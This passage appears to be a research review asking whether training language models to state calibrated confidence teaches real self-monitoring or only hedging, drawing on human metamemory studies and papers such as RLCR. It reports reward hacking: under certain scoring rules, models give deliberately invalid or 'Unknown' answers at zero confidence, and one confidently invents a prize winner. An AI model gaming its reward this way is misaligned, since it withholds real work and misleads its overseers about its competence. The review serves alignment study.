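# Does rewarding stated confidence teach a language model to monitor itself, or only to hedge?

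## The monitoring and control model and how it is measured

A large language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, either as a percentage or with a phrase such as "almost certainly". Developers can train a model to do this by rewarding it when its stated confidence fits the outcome, and after such training its stated confidence matches its accuracy better. It is less clear whether the model has learned to assess its own uncertainty, in a way that also affects whether it answers, checks its work or asks for help, or has only learned which expressions of doubt earn reward. Psychologists studying human memory faced a similar problem decades ago and dealt with it by distinguishing monitoring from control. Monitoring is the flow of information from a thinking process to whatever assesses it, and control is the use of that assessment to change the process.

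Suppose a user asks a model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. (The question comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.) The model writes that it is 60% sure, but gives a name anyway. We can't tell from this exchange whether the 60% reflects something inside the model that bears on this question, or whether the model would write "60%" under every question about an obscure prize. The answer also doesn't prove that the model ignored its doubt. Answering at 60% is sensible if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, but a mistake if it loses ten times as much. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to ask many questions and vary the stakes.

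### Monitoring and control in people

In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided mental work into an object level, which does the remembering or reasoning, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level. In control, the meta level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. They compared these two flows to a telephone handset, where speaking brings back no information and listening changes nothing at the other end, so a system can have either flow without the other. One of their diagrams shows a "spylike" mechanism, which receives information about a system but cannot control it.

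Their running example is a student preparing for an exam. Before starting, the student judges how hard each item will be to learn. During study, the student makes judgements of learning, which are predictions that an item now in memory will still be there at the test. When the student can't recall an answer, they may have a feeling of knowing, a judgement that the answer is in memory all the same. After answering, the student has some degree of confidence in the answer. These judgements guide acts of control, such as studying an item longer or abandoning a search for an answer. People with a stronger feeling of knowing search longer before they give up. The judgements made before an answer correlate only weakly with one another, which suggests that each reflects a somewhat different aspect of memory.

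Monitoring and control can both go wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled 49% of the items. In Nelson and Narens's own early experiments, people ranked the items they could not recall by feeling of knowing. The rankings were very consistent but hardly predicted which answers the same people would go on to recognise. Nelson and Narens compared this to a fun-house mirror, whose image is reliable but false. They therefore treated people's reports about their own minds as data to be explained, and looked for distortions in them. A language model could likewise state the same confidence every time it is asked the same question, even if that confidence hardly predicts whether its answer is right.

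### When to answer and when to hold back

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, worked out the control side for a single decision: whether to volunteer an answer or withhold it. In their model a person retrieves a best candidate answer and assesses its probability of being right, P. The person answers if P reaches a threshold and otherwise stays silent. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a right answer earns g, a wrong one costs l and silence earns nothing, then answering pays on average when

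P × g − (1 − P) × l ≥ 0, which is the same as P ≥ l / (g + l).

They tested this on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first answered every question and rated how likely each answer was to be right, then took the test again with the option to skip. Some won one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, while the others won one and lost ten. The formula puts the ideal thresholds for answering at 0.50 and 0.91, so a student who is 60% sure has good reason to answer under the mild penalty and skip under the harsh one. Students did shift in that direction. The thresholds that best fitted their choices averaged 0.61 and 0.84, and a rule of answering whenever confidence was above the threshold accounted for 92% of all choices. With the harsher penalty, accuracy among volunteered answers rose from 81.4% to 88.7%, but the share of all questions answered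 correctly fell from 44.6% to 39.1%.

A second experiment, with 30 students, is more instructive for language models. Koriat and Goldsmith mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which tend to draw confident wrong answers (in this case, Sydney). They measured association with gamma, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Gamma between confidence and correctness was 0.90 on the ordinary questions and 0.26 on the deceptive ones. Gamma between confidence and the choice to answer fell only from 0.95 to 0.88, so the students kept relying on their confidence even when it was a poor guide to correctness. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that gamma can shift when people merely become more confident overall, but an index of monitoring that corrects for this also fell, from 0.64 to 0.03. Being allowed to skip questions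 raised the students' accuracy from 28% to 75% on ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on deceptive ones. Declining to answer when confidence is low is therefore no evidence that confidence tracks correctness.

People can exercise control by giving a less precise answer as well as by withholding one. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to include this choice of "grain size", such as naming the decade when unsure of the year. A language model can also answer less precisely, and a count of its refusals would not include those answers.

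None of these experiments changed a student's confidence while holding the question fixed. An unfamiliar question could therefore have lowered the student's confidence rating and, separately, led the student not to answer. In a language model, researchers can change the internal confidence signal directly.

### Three links in a language model

The analogy needs care because a language model has no obvious meta level. One network produces both the answer and the statement about the answer. Kumaran and colleagues therefore draw the comparison only in terms of function. In their scheme, a model forms an answer along with some confidence signals, and a decision rule then compares confidence with a threshold. They make no claim about how the network carries out either step, and they allow that confidence may be just a by-product of producing the answer. Other researchers use the vocabulary far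 more loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that "metacognition" often means little more than prompting a model to review and revise its output.

Several quantities could serve as the internal signal. The answer probability is the probability that the model's output distribution gives to its answer, which researchers measure from outside the model. Output consistency is how concentrated the model's answers are when it attempts the same question many times, whether or not they are right. Both depend on the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute. Stated confidence is what the model writes, and it can differ from what all of these indicate. The same happens in people. Nelson and Narens point out that someone who has two strong candidate answers but can give only one may report low confidence in it.

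The question about training then comes apart into three links:

- from internal signal to report: whether stated confidence depends on the model's uncertainty about the answer;
- from signal or report to action: whether that uncertainty, or the statement of it, changes what the model does;
- from training to each of the other two: which of these dependencies the reward strengthens.

Rewarding stated confidence, usually with a scoring rule that gives the highest expected reward for honest probabilities, directly trains the model's reports of confidence, but not its actions. Its actions may stay the same, or they may change because the stated number becomes part of the text the model continues from, or because reports and actions depend on the same signal, which training has improved.

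Under a functional definition, real self-monitoring requires that a model's report depend on its own state on the question at hand, and that the same state guide its action. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. Liu and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether models engage in metacognition or superficially simulate it. Much of that debate doesn't matter under the functional definition, because a "simulation" that based both its report and its action on the model's state on each question would count as self-monitoring.

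The phrase "own state on this item" needs a more precise definition, since everything a model writes depends on its internal state somehow. The relevant state has to vary with the model's chance of being right on this particular question, and general facts about the question must not be able to substitute for it. A model that writes "60%" because questions about minor prizes tend to be hard has learned something true about questions, but it would write the same 60% for a minor prize it had seen a thousand times in its training data.

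In performed hedging, by contrast, a model expresses doubt because it suits the context or earns reward, regardless of how uncertain the model is about that answer. For example, a model might end every medical answer by advising the user to consult a doctor.

Mixed cases also exist and may turn out to be common. A model can report its confidence well but lack control, like the spy in Nelson and Narens's diagram. It states 20% confidence in its wrong answers and 90% in its right ones, yet submits them all, even when errors have serious consequences. A model can also base its control on a poor report, as with the students and Sydney. *Nudgeability* (2026) places reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, in this group. Its main finding is that they follow confidence signals without tracking their own competence. Finally, a model's actions could follow a good internal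 signal that its report doesn't reflect. Such a model would decline the right questions but misstate how sure it was.

### Calibration, discrimination and bias

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. The usual measure of its failure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

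ECE = Σ (nⱼ / N) × |fⱼ − aⱼ|

Here bin j holds nⱼ of the N answers, fⱼ is those answers' average confidence, and aⱼ is the share of them that are right. A score of zero is perfect.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the average squared gap between the confidence f and the outcome c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) × Σ (fᵢ − cᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Fleming and Lau split the score into three terms, Brier = O + C − R. O equals a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy. C measures calibration using the squares of the gaps in ECE. R, called resolution, measures how much accuracy varies across bins around the overall average, so it is higher when a model gives right and wrong answers different levels of confidence.

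Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers attached. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, researchers try every possible cut-off between "high" and "low" confidence, and for each one plot the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. The area has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

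AUROC = P(f_right > f_wrong) + ½ × P(f_right = f_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rescaling the confidence values without changing their order changes ECE but not AUROC.

The measures can give very different results for the same model. Three imaginary models, each right on 60% of its answers, illustrate this. The last is an example from Fleming and Lau, and the scores follow from the formulas.

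| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1 |

Training that turned "always 90%" into "always 60%" would remove the whole calibration error but teach the model nothing about which of its answers are wrong. At any confidence threshold, the model would still answer either everything or nothing. The model that states 90% and 80% has the worst calibration of the three and a slightly worse Brier score than the one that always states 60%, but a threshold of 85% would let through only its right answers.

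Psychologists use "sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence separates their correct judgements from their incorrect ones, and "bias" for a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Fleming and Lau imagine a person so shy that they rate every judgement as low confidence. We can't tell from those ratings how much insight the person has into their own accuracy. For models, the distinction matters most when researchers count refusals. A shift towards low confidence alone will make a model decline more often without making it better at choosing which questions to decline. More refusals after training are therefore evidence of monitoring only if they fall on questions that the model would have got wrong.

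*The future of metacognition research*, a review of the human literature, explains that AUROC is free of confidence bias but still varies with task performance. A model that guesses at random, for example, cannot tell its lucky answers from its unlucky ones, however good its monitoring. The measure meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the level of task ability at which an ideal judge of its own answers would produce the observed confidence pattern. Dividing it by actual task ability, d′, gives an efficiency, where 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence behind the decisions was not used in the confidence ratings. The correction can matter a lot. Liu and colleagues cite work by Cacioli in which AUROC and this ratio ranked models in fully opposite orders. But meta-d′ usually needs questions with fixed options, so AUROC is the practical choice for open-ended answers. If training also raised accuracy,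 a rise in AUROC may not reflect better monitoring.

Faithful calibration measures stated confidence against the model's own uncertainty rather than its accuracy. If a model gives the same wrong name on every attempt with a stated confidence of 95%, that confidence is faithful but poorly calibrated.

None of these measures touches action. For that, researchers want the coupling, the degree to which a change in the confidence signal changes what the model does. A first estimate comes from fitting a curve to choices, as Kumaran and colleagues did for abstention, that is, declining to answer:

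P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If b₁ is large and negative, the probability of abstaining drops sharply around a certain confidence level. The model's implicit threshold is the confidence at which it is equally likely to abstain or answer. If b₁ is near zero, abstention depends little on confidence. The fit alone shows that confidence and abstention are associated, but, as in the student experiments, it doesn't show that one causes the other.

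### Tests that separate monitoring from hedging

A model could score well on all of this by learning which kinds of question are hard. Three tests press further.

The easiest test to run is transfer to untrained tasks, in which researchers train a model to state its confidence on one kind of problem and then measure those statements on another. A model that monitors its own state should still report its confidence accurately on the new problems, whereas one that has only learned to match phrases to familiar question types should not. Neither result is conclusive. Successful transfer may reflect surface cues that apply across subjects, such as the obscurity of a name. A model that fails to transfer may still monitor itself on the trained task, since psychologists still dispute whether even human metacognition is one general ability or several specific ones. In a more demanding version, researchers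 train only the model's confidence reports and then check whether its actions also change.

Researchers can test whether a model's internal confidence signal causes it to abstain by changing that signal directly. One method is activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to see how its behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that is small compared with the best models of December 2026. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect whether its answers were right. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector on new questions and counted abstentions. The method's weakness is that they ranked questions by the gap between the probability of the best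 answer and the probability of the "abstain" option, so the vector may represent a tendency to abstain as well as confidence. A follow-up analysis tried to separate a shift in confidence from a change in the decision rule.

An intervention can also use words. *Nudgeability* supplies expressions of confidence or doubt, attributed in some runs to the model itself and in others to a reviewer or an expert, and compares their effects on how often the model delegates a problem to a tool. Its most useful measure is targeting, which is whether the model delegates more of the problems it fails unaided and fewer of those it can solve. A model may respond strongly to expressed doubt and still target poorly.

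Comparing a self-report with an outsider's prediction tests whether the report contains anything an observer could not have supplied. Nelson and Narens ran this test on people. A Target missed 15 general-knowledge questions and ranked them by the chance of recognising each answer later. An Observer who had watched the Target try and a Judge who had seen only the questions also made predictions. The Target predicted best, then the Observer, then the Judge, though only the difference between Target and Judge was statistically significant. So people have some private information about their own memories, but it is not very powerful. In related work, people's own predictions reached a gamma of 0.28, against 0.12 for the averaged predictions of their peers, but a table of how often people in general recall each answer reached 0.38. In another study, people's predictions rose to 0.58 when they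 saw that table, which scored 0.55 by itself.

If an outside predictor outperforms a model's own report, that therefore does not prove the model lacks access to its own state, just as it did not for people. The better test is whether the report adds information beyond what the outside predictor provides. Kumaran and colleagues used a version of this test, controlling for the difficulty of each question (from 20 runs of GPT-4o with the options shuffled), a score for how well retrieved documents covered it, and ten numbers summarising its wording. Such a control accounts only for the features it includes, so a model's use of an unmeasured cue can still be mistaken for self-knowledge.

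## What a reward for stated confidence pays for

The earliest training of stated confidence used worked examples instead of rewards. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to give a confidence with each answer to simple mathematics problems. Each example needed a target number, but nobody can observe the true probability that a model will answer a particular question correctly, so Lin and colleagues used the model's accuracy over a group of similar questions. GPT-3's stated confidence became reasonably well calibrated, even on types of problem that were not in its training. Neither its output probabilities nor a simple cue such as the size of the numbers explained the result. But every question in a group had the same target, so a model could have matched its targets by recognising the group and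 stating its average accuracy.

Proper scoring rules give honest probabilities the best expected score, so the trainer doesn't need a target confidence for each answer and only has to know whether the answer was right.

### How RLCR scores an answer

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put such a rule into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces many responses and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer, then an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and computes

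reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that one answer. At 60% confidence, a right answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one earns −0.36. At 90%, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence is honest. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², which rises with p. It is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model earns more on average by giving the likelier answer. In ordinary RL for reasoning models, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected reward is p whatever confidence the model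 states.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. The logarithmic score gives ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and on its own it also rewards honest probabilities. Added to the reward for correctness, it gives an honest model an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A coin-flip answer stated at 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. A model that deliberately writes a wrong answer and states zero confidence does better, scoring 0 + ln 1 = 0. But the reward heavily penalizes correct answers given with low confidence. A model that states 1% confidence scores 1 + ln 0.01, about −3.6, if it is right, and loses only 0.01 if it is wrong.

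Damani and colleagues proved that a scoring rule is safe in this respect if, at any stated confidence q, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being right. With the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2q, which is never above 1, but with the log score it has no upper limit.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions that a reward of f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one must meet. As q rises, f must rise and g must fall in the ratio (1 − q) to q, so that honest confidence earns the most on average. A right answer must also earn at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. RLCR only just meets this second condition, because both earn 0 at q = 0. If a developer doubled the Brier term to put more weight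 on calibration, a right answer at zero confidence would earn −1, and deliberate errors would earn more on average than honest attempts whenever p was below 0.5. With the log score, that threshold is about 0.65.

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Log score | Deliberate error at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0 |
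| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |

Models sometimes learn to exploit this loophole in real training. Damani and colleagues built a toy task in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with the log score, it learned to give invalid answers almost every time, so its accuracy was 0 and its calibration perfect. With RLCR, it got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, accuracy was only slightly lower with the log score (59.5%) than with RLCR (62.1%).

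Tan and colleagues did find the failure on ordinary datasets, using the even smaller Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. On the maths set DeepMath-103K, both the log score and the doubled Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the RLCR reward left it between 38% and 51%, depending on difficulty. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and, proportionally more, from 21% to 10% on the hardest. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but writing "Unknown" mainly on hard questions is also close to sensible abstention.

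Rewards that meet both conditions can still train models to express different levels of confidence. RLCR penalizes a model equally for being 20 points too confident and 20 points not confident enough. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize one of these errors more than the other, and the models they trained generally leaned toward the error that was penalized less. In theory all these rewards have the same optimum, but in practice how confident a model sounds overall depends partly on which formula its trainer chooses.

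### Training only the number

A log score is safe when the model cannot change its answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) let the model answer first, froze the answer, and applied the reward only to the confidence that followed, a whole number from 0 to 10. They cut off the extremes to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. Because the answers did not change, better answers cannot explain the rise in AUROC.

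Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did without reinforcement learning. Their method, also called ConfTuner, reads the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence level from 0% to 100%, and computes the expected Brier score over all of them:

loss = Σ πᵢ × (c − i/100)²

Here πᵢ is the model's probability of writing i%. If the answer was wrong, the loss is smallest when the model puts all the probability on 0%. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model writes the level closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four GPUs. On HotpotQA, the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.48 to 0.04, but its AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.74. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct remained badly calibrated there, with an error of 0.42. For Ministral-8B, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.79.

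Damani and colleagues also tried rewarding calibration alone, starting from a Qwen2.5-7B that had already been through ordinary RL. When the Brier reward applied to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and accuracy fell to zero. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy did not collapse, and calibration error on HotpotQA was a fairly low 0.08. But AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, which is close to the result for the imaginary model that assigns 60% confidence to every question.

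Damani and colleagues suspect the starting model, since ordinary RL may have left it with too little variety in what it wrote. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give a mathematical reason why that would matter. The push that training gives to a confidence value i is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is again the probability that the model writes that value, uᵢ is the value's expected score, and J is the model's current average score. If a model writes "20%" once in a thousand answers, the push towards "20%" is only a thousandth of the difference in score, however much better 20% would be. Before training, Qwen3-8B and two other small open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses.

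Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on maths problems. Calibration error fell but AUROC did not rise. The model moved probability among a few high confidence values until its average confidence was about right. On one set of maths problems its accuracy was 39.1% lower than on another, yet its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. To fix this, they add a round of supervised training before the RL. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. This improved both calibration and AUROC with all five RL methods they tested.

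Starting with a narrow range of confidence ratings doesn't always prevent learning. The Llama model in *Rewarding Doubt* also began by rating nearly everything 8 or above, but it used a much wider range after training. It had only eleven values to choose from, and it was trained with the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. Either difference might have helped, but nobody has tested them separately.

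### What RLCR changed in Qwen2.5-7B

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. They trained a second copy with ordinary RL and asked it for its confidence afterwards. To test other ways of judging this second copy's answers, they also measured its answer probability and trained two separate classifiers to predict whether each answer was right. The test questions included all the needed paragraphs. The columns for other tasks average six datasets of trivia, science, maths and common sense, none used in training.

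| Source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RL, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary RL, answer probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Classifier trained with log loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier trained with Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
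| RLCR, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary RL (62.1% against 63.0%), while reducing calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. The baseline AUROC was easy to beat, though, because the model trained with ordinary RL stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer. The probability that model assigned to its answers was far too high on average, but it had an AUROC of 0.72. Without any confidence training, it therefore separated right from wrong answers about as well as the confidence stated after RLCR. RLCR may have taught the model to express a signal it already had rather than given it a new one.

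The averages for other tasks cover a wide range of results. RLCR's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74 on four of the six datasets, but 0.60 on the obscure facts of SimpleQA and 0.55 on the graduate-level science of GPQA. On CommonsenseQA, where both models got about 91% right, RLCR's calibration error was 0.30 and that of ordinary RL was only 0.09. The model trained with ordinary RL stated nearly 100% confidence on every dataset, and only on this one was its accuracy close to that. But its AUROC on the same questions was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR.

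Another check is whether the model's confidences are compatible with one another. If repeated sampling produces several different answers and only one can be right, the model's confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the sums clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they went above it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to a list of candidate answers, each with its own confidence. For example, the model might give 0.40 to tuberculosis, 0.30 to pneumonia and 0.30 to bronchitis. When only one answer can be right, a separate reward for format keeps the total at or below 1.

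Results with other models and data are weaker. When Damani and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.58 on that dataset, though it rose from 0.59 to 0.71 on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths reached an AUROC of 0.67 on maths, against 0.78 for the classifiers. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the maths training and tested on a set that included harder competition problems. RLCR reached 0.58, no better than the base model, and a separate classifier reached 0.72. On other subjects, RLCR reached 0.54 and the classifier 0.51, so neither was much use. RLCR also lowered accuracy on maths by two percentage points.

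One of the published maths responses suggests that the model can state less than full confidence without having detected its mistake. The task is to work out how many different films five friends saw. The model fails to subtract some of the films they watched together and gets 71 instead of 63. In its analysis, it raises doubts about the wording of the question but never mentions the subtraction, and it gives a confidence of 0.6. Damani and colleagues found such analyses generic. When they first trained the model on about 500 step-by-step analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, AUROC on maths rose to 0.78.

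### The same score from a lookup table

An AUROC well above 0.5 can come from knowledge about kinds of question. Suppose a model answers half of its questions with 90% accuracy and the other half with 30% accuracy, so that it is right 60% of the time overall. It could state its confidence in these ways:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
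| 90% on one half, 30% on the other | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The AUROC of 0.81 is the probability that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Three quarters of the right answers have a stated confidence of 90%, and seven eighths of the wrong ones have 30%, so the right answer has the higher confidence with probability 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. The two tie with probability 0.31, which adds about 0.16. All three policies are perfectly calibrated, but the reward is higher for those that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

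Now suppose the two halves are recognisable topics, say capital cities and minor scientific prizes. A lookup table with two entries, 90% for capitals and 30% for prizes, earns the full 0.45. A model that examines how firmly it remembers each answer and arrives at the same two numbers earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine how a model arrives at them. A model that can tell which of its answers about prizes are right can earn more, up to 0.60, so the reward does encourage monitoring of individual answers where a model is capable of it. But the lookup table already takes the model more than a third of the way from 0.36 to 0.60, and its AUROC of 0.81 is higher than RLCR achieved on HotpotQA.

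The HotpotQA training data contained such a visible cue, because anyone who read the paragraphs could see whether the needed facts were missing. RLCR's AUROC was 0.80 when the test questions also had paragraphs missing, but fell to 0.69 when all the needed paragraphs were present. The separate classifiers' AUROCs fell similarly, from 0.77 and 0.79 to about 0.66. A missing paragraph is a good reason for doubt, but noticing it requires no access to the model's own state. Finding out which sources trained models use requires separate experiments.

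### What the separate classifier shows about self-knowledge

RLCR's lead over the classifiers does not show that a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't. On HotpotQA, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.66, each with a margin of error of 0.04, so the lead is too small to support that conclusion. The gap on unfamiliar tasks is larger, 0.68 against 0.58 and 0.60, but the two sides differed in more than who was judging. RLCR judged its own answers, while the classifiers judged those of the model trained with ordinary RL, and only RLCR wrote out an analysis before giving a number.

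Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why RLCR transferred better: the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, it learned while its own accuracy was changing, and it uses the same internal representations to answer and to judge. Only the shared representations would resemble self-knowledge. They also trained new classifiers to read RLCR's analyses, with the stated confidence removed. The analyses helped small classifiers, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier could judge about equally well from a plain solution, so a capable outside reader could find the same evidence without the analyses.

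The classifiers also started as copies of the same Qwen2.5-7B base model, so they shared most of its knowledge and gaps. Their better score on maths therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks private information.

A better test is to have models judge one another's answers. Li and colleagues had their trained Llama rate the answers of GPT-4o, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2024. Llama's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.63, against 0.59 for GPT-4o's own. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so what it learned in confidence training must include a general skill at judging questions and answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a more symmetrical experiment, in which Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to predict both their own correctness and the other's on multiple-choice exam questions. Neither had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's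 correctness better than Llama did.

This doesn't rule out private information, because the two models may find the same questions hard. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activations the question produced either in that model or in a different one. Over all questions, the two kinds of classifier did equally well. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better for factual questions, but not for maths. So a model can contain some information about its own knowledge that other models lack, as people do about their memories. This information will hardly show up on a standard benchmark, and RLCR's reward on such a benchmark will hardly depend on it.

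### No reward for acting on the number

The RLCR formula has no term for what the model does with its stated confidence, q. Tan and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward equals an average score over quizzes with different penalties for wrong answers. Each quiz gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for skipping, and deducts t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. By the formula that Koriat and Goldsmith used for their students, answering scores at least as well as skipping, on average, when the chance of being right is at least t. Suppose a fixed rule submits the model's answer at every value of t below q and skips otherwise. Averaging the scores with weight 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward, which is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The rule for when to answer is therefore built into the reward formula, and the model only supplies q.

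During training, RLCR gives the model no incentive to skip a question, however unlikely its answer is to be right. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, while an attempt with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the chance of being right. The doubled Brier term does favor "Unknown" when that chance is below half, but this is unintended, whereas some developers reward abstention on purpose.

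For example, when asked who won another obscure prize, the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award for 2018, Qwen2.5-7B trained with RLCR reasoned that it would need to look the winner up, then named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek". Its analysis noted that the name is not well known in oceanography, and it stated a confidence of 0.25. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The model trained with ordinary RL gave a different wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model's stated confidence was much better, but both models gave the user an invented winner.

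Developers can write a program outside the model that reads its stated confidence and decides what to do. Damani and colleagues did this by sampling many answers to each question and taking a vote weighted by stated confidence, which was more accurate than a plain majority vote. Li and colleagues also did this, sending the answers with the lowest confidence to GPT-4o for revision. Choosing those answers by ConfTuner's confidence raised accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 9.3% more than choosing them by the untrained model's confidence.

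## How the same question was tested in people and animals

Psychologists have trained people with almost the same formula as RLCR. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, asked adults recruited online to judge which of two images had brighter lines, 270 times a session for eight sessions. After each choice, participants rated their confidence from 1 (very low) to 4 (very high). For 29 of them, the points they earned depended on those ratings. Carpenter and colleagues treated the four ratings as a 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right, and scored each choice as

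score = 1 − (c − q)²

where q is that chance and c is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one. This is one minus the Brier score. Unlike the RLCR reward, it has no separate bonus for being right. A control group of 32 people earned points for managing the task with dimmer images, which are harder to tell apart. Both groups saw their points after every 27 choices.

The computer adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75% correct, so better confidence ratings could not simply reflect greater accuracy. Everyone also took a test without feedback before and after the eight sessions. It included a kind of image they had not trained on and a memory task in which they picked which of two images they had seen before.

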